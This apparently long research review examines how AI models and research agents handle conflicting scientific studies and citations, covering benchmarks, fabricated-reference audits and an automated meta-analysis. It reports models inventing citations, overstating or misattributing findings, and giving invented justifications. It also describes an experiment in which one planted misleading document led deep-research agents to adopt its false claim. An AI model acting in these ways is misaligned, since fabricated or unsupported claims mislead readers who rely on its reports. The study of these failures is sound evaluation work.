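For the other three states, the four models the team used through online services matched the reviewers' conclusion more than 90% of the time. This is less impressive for apparent conflicts, because the question already named the condition that resolved the conflict, such as the cell type. Someone using an AI tool would probably ask the broad question and depend on the tool to identify the condition.

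Scores fell sharply on the 780 substantive conflicts. The models matched the reviewers in 4% to 34% of cases, even when the researchers told them the conflict was substantive and instructed them to choose a conclusion. The table shows outcomes as shares of all 780 questions, calculated from the published counts. A language model classified the failures. The remaining answers failed for other reasons, including borderline cases in the marking.

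| Model | Matched the reviewers | Chose no conclusion | Chose a different conclusion that a supplied study supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4% | 86% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7% | 75% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 67% | 11% |
| MedGemma-27B | 11% | 72% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 69% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 13% | 55% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34% | 21% | 28% |

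Across the eight models, 69% of the failed answers were hedges, which listed opposed findings without saying which was better supported. Only 1.5% misread a study. Gemini 3.6 Flash hedged much less. Its most common failure was to choose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not preferred. If those answers also counted as correct, its score would rise from 34% to 62%.

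Some answers marked wrong may deserve credit. One question asked how a variant of the MTHFR gene relates to colorectal cancer. The reviewers answered that it raises the risk. Gemini answered that it lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review from the supplied abstracts, and the judge marked this wrong. The reviewers may have had a good reason for their choice, but it would not be careless to trust the meta-analysis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations can have partial support when studies conflict this sharply.

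Telling the models what kind of conflict they faced doubled the share of answers that committed to one position, from 10% to 20%, but the share that matched the reviewers rose only from 12.9% to 13.8%. The answers also became less consistent and less well supported by the abstracts. Some models gave a reason for their choice that wasn't in the abstracts, or retracted their conclusion in the limitations section.

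The set-up probably made the task harder than a real review. The models saw only abstracts and had to answer in about 220 words. The two Qwen models and GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning switched off, and Gemini ran with the minimum. MiniMax kept its default reasoning and still matched the reviewers only 13% of the time, so reasoning doesn't guarantee agreement, but one model is weak evidence. The test also left out the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

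The exact percentages also depend on the judge. Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded 144 of the answers on substantive conflicts and accepted 24% of them, compared with 15% for the main judge. Both figures are far below those for the other states, so the gap is real, though its size is uncertain.

### Too little doubt about weak studies

An earlier benchmark, MedEvidence, revealed close to the opposite fault. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, along with the studies behind each conclusion, in full text where freely available and as abstracts otherwise. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. A model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or the data insufficient, so it can express doubt and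 still be right.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, scored 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. The best clinician who tried the questions scored below 75% under a time limit, so the models' errors are partly due to the difficulty of the task.

The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a firmer answer that looked plausible. In one example, two studies compared early with delayed HIV treatment and counted cases of a dangerous inflammatory reaction. One found no significant difference, and the other found a significantly higher risk with early treatment. The model answered that the risk was higher. The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases, the diagnosis was subjective, and in one study the people diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received.

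Models can also be wrong because they count the conclusions of individual studies instead of pooling the results. Three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, so the model's answer was that there was no difference. But the pooled result favoured continuous compressions, with a survival ratio of 1.21 (interval 1.01 to 1.46). Pooling is done partly to detect effects that single trials are too small to confirm, and a model loses that benefit when it treats each non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

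Accuracy depended heavily on agreement between the sources. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study individually pointed to the correct answer, and 41% of the time when none did. The researchers measured agreement by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer from each study separately, so the figures partly reflect how consistently the model interprets studies. Still, a synthesis is most needed for questions on which single studies mislead.

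A longer prompt that told the models to consider each study's design, population and level of evidence did not remove the problem. Medical fine-tuning did not help either. None of the 25 models is newer than 2025, but newer agents in SciConBench sometimes made the same kind of error. The Cochrane reviews had appeared by April 2024, so their conclusions may have been in some models' training data, which would make the scores too high.

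### The order of the documents

A model should draw the same conclusion from two studies whichever one it reads first. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested this in six small open-weight models with 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it.

| Pages supplied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
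| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. The models did worse with the incorrect page first than with no pages. Their stated probabilities were little help in spotting wrong answers. A model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average when it saw only the correct page, and by 46 when it saw only the incorrect one. Han and colleagues identified risky answers better by adding a second program that estimated the chance of a confident mistake, but they had to train it on questions with known answers.

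Polzak and colleagues also shuffled the sources for their best models and found no significant change in accuracy. The two results are compatible, because random shuffling puts the misleading study first on some questions and last on others, so individual answers could change while the average stays the same. Polzak and colleagues also used larger models and gave them research papers instead of consumer web pages. The size of the order effect in current frontier models is unknown, but a user can easily check a particular synthesis by running it again with the documents in reverse order.

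### Summaries that claim more than the studies

Before a model can weigh studies, it has to represent each one correctly. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. The study counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the limits on who it applied to ("the drug helps patients"), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

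In one case, researchers concluded that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them. This leaves out the doses, the duration and the comparison, and adds a claim about safety.

When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised full medical articles, their summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion compared with human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to a significant difference, with generalised conclusions in 40% of its summaries and 20% of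 the abstracts.

Grawitch objects in the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that looser wording is different from exaggerated evidence, and that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. The objection has some force, since changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" is often harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. But dropped details matter more when studies conflict, because they may reconcile the findings. For example, a summary of the cholesterol research that omits the cell types makes an apparent conflict look like a direct contradiction.

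No one seems to have published a direct retest with current models. A follow-up survey, *Generics in science communication*, found that language models rated scientific conclusions and unqualified general claims more highly than laypeople and experts did. This could be one reason the models write such claims so readily.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the newest related evidence, though on a different question. Zyskind asked AI systems whether anyone had already studied a given research question. One set had 40 questions from newly accepted papers, so no earlier paper should have answered them. The systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered a question almost completely, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the same papers separately, the systems rejected 31 of the 34. Current models therefore still overstate what a paper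 shows, but they can catch most of these errors when checking the paper is their only task.

### One misleading document

The fixed-set experiments assume that every document is a real study or at least an ordinary web page. A research agent on the open web may also find false material that looks credible. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, simulated this in a closed environment. Adding a single misleading document raised the average share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Extra verification before or after the research lowered the share, but not to zero.

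*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar experiment with business-style records instead of scientific papers. The agents often retrieved records that contradicted the false document and still repeated its answer. Here too, a general instruction to verify claims helped only partly.

Zhu's team kept only documents that five models had all identified as false when checking them one at a time. Because of this selection, the checks do not measure how well models detect falsehoods in general. Three of the five models also powered agents in the test, however, and the results show that an agent can adopt a claim that its own underlying model had rejected in a dedicated check. Most disputes in published research are between honest studies, and these experiments do not measure how agents handle those. The experiments matter more for agents that search freely than for pipelines that accept only studies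 meeting written criteria.

### False consensus and excessive hedging

MedEvidence found that some models drew firm conclusions from weak studies, while Zhang and colleagues found that some failed to draw a conclusion even when told to. The same model can make both mistakes if it labels a real conflict as explained in the classification task, then leaves that conflict unresolved in its answer.

Outright false consensus was fairly uncommon in the classification task. The models labelled 50.6% of substantive conflicts correctly and 34.9% as apparent conflicts, so they labelled at most 14.5% "compatible". False consensus may be more common in long syntheses, since all three tools that summarised the Spanish plume articles for Al Kalbani and colleagues overstated how much the articles agreed.

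The format of the answer probably affects which fault appears. In MedEvidence the models had to pick one of five labels, and they tended to pick firm ones. In Zhang's test they wrote a short text with a section for limitations, where they could mention everything without reaching a conclusion. *CalBrief* (2026), a small pilot study with 16 sets of papers, found that three models rated the strength of evidence too cautiously, and traced most of this to an enlarged set of labels. But the models, questions and sources also differed between these studies. Isolating the effect of format would require testing the same models on the same conflicting studies and varying only the answer format.

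Hedging can also hide a judgement the model is able to give. When Zyskind required a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the 40 new research questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. For each of the other five systems, the gap between these two rates was at least 30 percentage points. On a mixed set, the six systems separated studied from unstudied questions with 89% to 99% accuracy. This matters because a model that always answered "unstudied" would have scored 100% on the 40 new questions. When Zyskind built the answer from Astra's separate judgement and its checks of the cited papers, the share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%.

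Zyskind tested 22 models and found that the more capable ones judged more accurately and hedged more. In Zhang's test, the strongest models hedged least. The instructions may explain the difference, because Zhang asked for a clear principal answer and Zyskind asked ordinary questions without that instruction. Saying whether a question has been studied is also easier than deciding between trials that disagree. Asking for a verdict in a separate session is therefore worth trying on a disputed literature, though none of these experiments shows that it would improve the verdict in such cases.

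### Verdict or suspended judgement

Whether hedging is a fault depends on what a synthesis should deliver, and two benchmarks score it differently. Zhang and colleagues fail an answer that declines to choose in a substantive conflict, "even if scientifically defensible". In MedEvidence, "uncertain effect" is a correct answer when the Cochrane reviewers reached that conclusion.

There are good reasons to require a verdict. The reviewers kept only conflicts in which they thought one conclusion clearly had better support, for example because a randomised trial contradicted preliminary findings. An answer that gives both sides equal weight omits that difference and leaves the weighing to the reader, who usually knows less about the studies. A doctor also has to decide how to treat the patient even when studies disagree. And if an answer only lists findings, it has no conclusion that anyone could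 later show to be wrong.

The argument against this is that some evidence really is balanced, and a system rewarded only for choosing a side will learn to choose one anyway. When Zhang's team instructed models to commit, the models invented reasons and contradicted themselves more often, which shows what this can look like. Four abstracts are also a weak basis for a verdict, and a careful reviewer might say that they lean towards one side and ask for the full papers.

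An answer can meet both demands if it separates the direction of the evidence from the confidence it justifies. For the six invented studies discussed earlier, such an answer might read as follows:

> The evidence suggests a small benefit, but confidence is low. Pooling all six studies gives an effect of 0.175, and the interval excludes zero under only some methods. The effect falls to 0.045 without the two studies that relied on participants' questionnaires, and rises to 0.305 without the two that lasted only a month. The two studies with neither weakness found effects of 0.30 and 0.05, and together they are too imprecise to be conclusive. The most useful next step would be a large trial that lasts at least three months and has doctors confirm the outcomes.

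This answer gives a direction, so it can turn out to be wrong. Readers can also see how little it would take to reverse the conclusion and which studies to argue about. If the evidence leaned neither way, the system could report that in the same form, provided it explained why neither side's studies deserved more weight.

Evaluators could reward this kind of answer by asking for a probability and scoring it with the Brier score:

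Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false

Lower scores are better. Suppose the evidence lets a system pick the right side 60% of the time. If it claims certainty every time, its average score is 0.40. If it always says 50%, it scores 0.25, and if it says 60%, it scores 0.24. With evidence this weak, declining to pick a side scores almost as well as giving the accurate probability, and claiming certainty scores much worse. Needless hedging also worsens the score. If the evidence lets a system be right 90% of the time, it scores 0.09 by saying 90% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

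Scoring the system's answers still requires a correct answer, and a panel's preferred reading of four abstracts is an unreliable one. A better test would use questions that a later large trial has settled and give the system only the earlier, conflicting studies.

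## Counts of fabricated and unsupported citations

Few readers can test an AI synthesis against a later trial, but anyone can follow its citations. A citation can go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | Invented example | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | A made-up trial of vitamin D in night-shift nurses | Bibliographic databases |
| The details are wrong | A real trial listed with another paper's identifier | The publisher's record |
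| The work does not support the claim | A real trial in adults, cited as evidence about infants | The text of the trial |
| The journal has retracted the work | A trial with falsified data | The retraction notice |

Researchers have counted citations to non-existent works on a huge scale, because software can check whether a work exists. Claims that the cited source doesn't support seem to be far more common, but finding them requires reading the source.

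### The audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 onwards. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers posted before peer review, and from a 10% sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central.

The team looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. A second search left 1.54% unmatched, and the team looked for those in Google Scholar. Google Scholar sometimes lists a work only because another paper cites it, so a fake reference can get an entry. Zhao and colleagues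 explain in the supplement that they accepted such entries only if the title had at least three citations or mentions.

An unmatched reference is not necessarily fake. It may have a formatting error or come from a journal that the databases do not cover, and some references failed to match before chatbots existed. The team therefore took November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, as the baseline and counted only the rise above it, adjusting for changes in which journals and other venues authors cited:

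fabrication rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate in November 2022

fabricated references = fabrication rate × total references

If 0.10% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.37% are now, the estimated fabrication rate is the difference, 0.27%. About 73% of the references now unmatched are therefore probably fake, but the method doesn't identify which ones.

By August 2025, the estimated rate of fabricated references was 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. That amounts to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month, almost two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. The PubMed Central count appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, but a third or more of that total is projected from an exponential curve, which was used for the last four months of the year.

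As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives. In every archive, the share they judged fake agreed with the estimate within the margin of error. That margin is close to ten percentage points either way, so the check supports only the rough size of the estimate. The estimate is probably too low, because the team excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title and accepted references that paired real titles with invented authors.

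### Which papers contain them

Fabricated references are spread across many papers, with a few in each. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.018 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references rose by 1.43 points. Zhao and colleagues think authors probably accept a mixture of real and invented suggestions from a language model without checking them all. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references, which is consistent with this explanation.

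Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers with few authors. Last authors on affected papers had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than comparable authors, depending on the archive. A journal's prestige is a weak guide to its rate, because the most cited tenth of journals had clearly lower rates and the least cited tenth clearly higher ones, but there was no steady trend in between.

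Peer review removed few of the fabricated references. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. An AI system that reads only peer-reviewed papers will therefore still encounter fabricated references.

### The count in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another large count in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They started from the identifier that PubMed assigns to each article it lists. The count covered 97.1 million references with such an identifier, in about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

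The team's software retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two didn't match, the software searched four databases for the cited work. A reference counted as fabricated if no database contained the work, and as an error if the work existed under a different identifier. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the team used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles.

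They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and the rate rose steeply:

| Period | Papers with at least one | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the detector had a precision of 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabrications. The team did not estimate recall, so the number of fabrications the detector missed is unknown. The letter also does not establish the cause. Possible explanations include AI writing tools and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

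Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, which may explain part of the gap. The gap still matters for AI syntheses because a system that summarises reviews inherits their references. Few readers would have had any warning, since publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

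### Why the two counts differ

Both teams found that the sharp rise began in mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ widely. The papers in Topaz's audit had about 39 checked references each, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers works out to about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, about twenty times as high.

Topaz's figure is probably lower mainly because the audit relied on PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so Topaz's software could catch it only if the reference carried one that belonged to another paper. The audit excluded the 28 million references without identifiers, where most fakes would be expected. Zhao's team included such references, and their hand check supports their higher figure, so it is the better estimate of how common fabrication is. Topaz's method, however, identifies particular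 references, which a journal can then correct.

Other counts use different definitions. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) counted references in peer-reviewed conference papers that cited non-existent works or had badly wrong author lists. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a search of 2.2 million references in computer science papers that flagged 2,530, or about 0.12%, as potentially problematic. These rates can't be compared without checking which faults each one includes.

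### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

Fabricated references have also appeared in a government report. In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, which had more than 500 references. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the cited works did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it.

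The report also misdescribed real research. It cited one review to support psychotherapy over medication, but one of the review's authors told NOTUS that it had not covered psychotherapy. The White House blamed formatting problems. The government replaced the faulty references, and the health department said the substance of the report was unchanged, which suggests that some of its claims never depended on the cited works. *The Washington Post* found traces of OpenAI's tools in the web addresses of some references. This is good evidence that somebody used AI to gather references, but it doesn't show who wrote the claims.

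### How often models invent references

The best-known figures are out of date. Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots for references for systematic reviews and found that GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references and Google's Bard 91.4%. Rates in newer tests vary widely, depending mainly on whether the model can consult real records.

Models answering from memory still invent many of their references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, from 2025, reports that GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental health. The rate was 6% for depression but 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. The 13 models in *GhostCite* invented between 14% and 95% of their references. Almost all of the references dated 2025 were invented, which suggests that the models were relying on training data from before 2025.

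Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a test in which eight generations of ChatGPT models wrote legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The rate of invented citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases, and less famous ones, so they had more chances to make errors.

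Giving models real records to cite nearly eliminates fabricated citations. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models choose references from a list of real papers, and no model invented more than 1.2% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 invented 0.09%, and GPT-5 invented none. Opus 4.8 is the newest Claude model in these tests, and stronger ones have since appeared, but a system's design probably still matters more than its model.

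Research agents fall in between, because they search but can still write a false web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems of 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Internet Archive, so those pages probably never existed. When newer models could call a link-checking tool, their share of dead links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

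### Real sources that do not support the claim

Human authors often cite papers for claims the papers do not support. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* gives an earlier estimate that about 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate, half of them seriously. The error rate of an AI synthesis should therefore be compared with that figure rather than with zero.

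Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested nine public search and research tools in August 2025 on 303 questions. Their software split each answer into statements and built two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid recorded which sources a statement cited. The other recorded which sources actually supported it, as judged by GPT-5. Two measures compare the grids:

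citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all supporting statement-source pairs

In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 57%. There are ten supporting pairs, so its thoroughness is four out of ten, or 40%. The table shows results for the five research agents. A relevant statement counts as unsupported here if none of the listed sources backs it up.

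| Agent | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79% | 13% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58% | 98% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50% | 54% |

These figures are rough. GPT-5's judgements of whether sources supported the claims correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators on 100 cases. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table but 40.3% in the text. All five products have changed since the study.

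*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions and checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim.

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
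| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would have found almost nothing wrong. Letting the models search more lowered the share of supported claims. It fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

The test may be too harsh because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the writer may not have meant it to cover. Some supported claims also have the wrong citation beside them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of claims had support from a source cited elsewhere in the same answer. Such a claim may be true, but a reader who follows its link won't find the evidence.

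*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where these errors arise in three open-source systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In one system, AI-Q, the agent that copied snippets from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of them. The agent that combined material into research notes made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, although many of these were missing citations rather than false statements. The main agent, which assembles the final report, was the source of 84.7% of the errors traced in AI-Q's reports, and about 31% of that agent's errors were claims its notes did not support. Copying was much more reliable than combining, as it was in the Spanish plume test.

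### Retracted papers in reviews

Retraction doesn't stop people from citing a paper. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* reports that fake papers from one journal received an average of 4.3 citations before retraction and 4.1 afterwards. Some of the later citations may come from manuscripts finished before the retraction, but a careful check just before publication would have caught many of them.

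*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identifies 17 systematic reviews that each cited at least three paper-mill articles. One of these reviews cited 13 that had been retracted. The US federal government cited one of the 17 reviews in a January 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks. Tay warns that reviewers can summarise and cite one unreliable paper repeatedly until it becomes part of a field's apparent consensus.

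### Checking one citation

Suppose an AI synthesis states that vitamin D supplements prevent respiratory infections in children and cites the 2025 review by Jolliffe and colleagues. A full check has five steps.

1. Resolve the identifier. Most papers have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. It has to lead to the right paper. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its invented references in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, and 21 of them opened real but unrelated articles.

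2. Match the details. The title, authors, journal and year should agree with the publisher's record. A bare listing in Google Scholar is not enough, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there with no paper behind them.

3. Find the passage. The review does contain a favourable result for children aged 1 to 15, so at this point the citation looks sound.

4. Compare the scope of the passage with the claim. The result comes from a subgroup, and the review did not establish that the effect depends on age. The review supports "children in these trials had fewer infections on vitamin D, but the evidence for a benefit specific to children is weak". The synthesis claimed more than that.

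5. Look for a retraction or correction on the publisher's page and in PubMed. This is worth repeating just before publication.

*Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layered check for gastroenterology journals. Ordinary software can do most of steps 1, 2 and 5 for hundreds of references at once. Steps 3 and 4 need a reader, and it is less clear whether an AI can be that reader. The models in *GhostCite* were right only 38% of the time when asked to validate citations, which is worse than guessing. Newer systems did much better in Zyskind's test, catching most overstated claims by checking the cited papers separately. A second model in a fresh session is therefore a reasonable first filter for a long reference list, with a person reading the sources behind the main conclusions.

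### When every citation passes

A synthesis can pass this check on every citation yet mislead by leaving out relevant studies. In the six-study example, a report could cite only the three favourable studies and describe each one correctly, but still double the estimated effect.

Research agents often give only one side of a debate. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked them debate questions worded to favour one answer and found that between 55% and 95% of answers, depending on the agent, contained no statements for one of the two sides. GPT-5 Deep Research, which had the most accurate citations, was at the lower end, but more than half of its answers were still one-sided.

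The omission can also be in the sources a report cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents together justify. One report in the paper's test concluded that combining three techniques would keep a large AI model fast. Each technique had evidence behind it, but no source reported a test of all three together, so checking each citation separately would find support and miss the problem.

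To measure smoothing, the team had one AI agent search all of a report's cited documents for evidence in favour of each main conclusion, while another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model sorted the findings by topic and scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The team treats a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of four question sets, the systems scored as follows:

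| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

Scoring requires judgement. Two people who scored 73 conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the cases that the AI judge had flagged as materially misleading. The true shares may therefore be lower, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between Gemini and GPT-5.6.

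One cause is that agents often cite documents after reading only short search excerpts, which often omit a study's limitations. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither change worked nearly as well alone. A user can make both changes by uploading the papers and asking for the conditions and contrary findings that bear on each conclusion. This won't reveal studies the system never cited, which a reader can find only by looking through the records it discarded.

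## Two cases in which an AI synthesis answered a disputed question

A finished synthesis can contain several of these errors at once, and scores for separate steps do not show how the errors combine. Two published cases are detailed enough to trace this. In July 2026, a system called AutoSynthesis ran a meta-analysis on whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages. In March 2025, a small journal published a review of climate science that lists the chatbot Grok 3 as lead author and rejects the accepted explanation of global warming.

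### A meta-analysis in half an hour

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of AI agents that plans a review, searches, selects studies and extracts their results. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, while ordinary code did the statistics. The user supplies only a research question.

Human researchers had already addressed the persuasion question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the language model was more persuasive. The paper found no significant difference overall and concluded that language models can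 match human persuaders, but that success depends strongly on the setting. Maier and Feuerriegel also worked on AutoSynthesis.

AutoSynthesis retrieved 28 records, kept 25 after checking titles and abstracts, and kept 19 after checking the full text. Eleven of those yielded no usable statistics, which left eight studies with 20 effect sizes. The run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50.

| | Human review | AutoSynthesis |
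|---|---|---|
| Records screened | 112 | 28 |
| Studies pooled | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| I² | 76.0% | 88.3% |

If the results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.143 means that the average person who saw the language model's message scored higher than about 56% of the comparison group. With a g of 0.02, the figure is 51%.

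### How close is "close agreement"?

Taherinezhad and colleagues say their result shows "close agreement" with expert work, partly because the two estimates differ by 0.123, which is within a tolerance of 0.20. The human estimate was 0.02, so any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 would have been within the tolerance, including one showing that humans persuade better. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.20 small, but this dispute is about small effects, so the tolerance covers most of the answers in dispute.

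The tolerance comes from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts reanalysed the original data behind one claim. The main tolerance was 0.05, and 34% of the reanalyses came that close to the original result. With a tolerance four times as wide, the share rose to 57%. AutoSynthesis meets only the wider tolerance, but the project's analysts all worked from the same data, and two reviews that select their own studies will differ more.

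The two intervals overlap only from 0.059 to 0.093, about a fifth of the AutoSynthesis interval, and neither contains the other review's estimate. The AutoSynthesis team nevertheless writes that the estimates "overlapped to a large extent". The team also reports a correlation of 0.69 for seven effect sizes that appear in both reviews. With so few points, this correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and two sets of numbers can correlate well even when one set is consistently too high.

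One review concludes that language models persuade slightly better, while the other finds no clear difference. The paper also mentions tests in education and psychology, but it reports detailed results only for persuasion, so the claim of close agreement rests mainly on this comparison.

### The studies behind the two estimates

AutoSynthesis included five of the seven studies in the human review, a recall of 71%. Its search did not find one of the missing studies, and it could not obtain the PDF of the other. Those two studies had 9,145 of the 17,422 participants, so the five it included had less than half. The team also reports a "corrected" recall of 86%, apparently by counting the study that the system found but could not read. That is a reasonable way to judge the search, but the estimate still leaves out that study's data.

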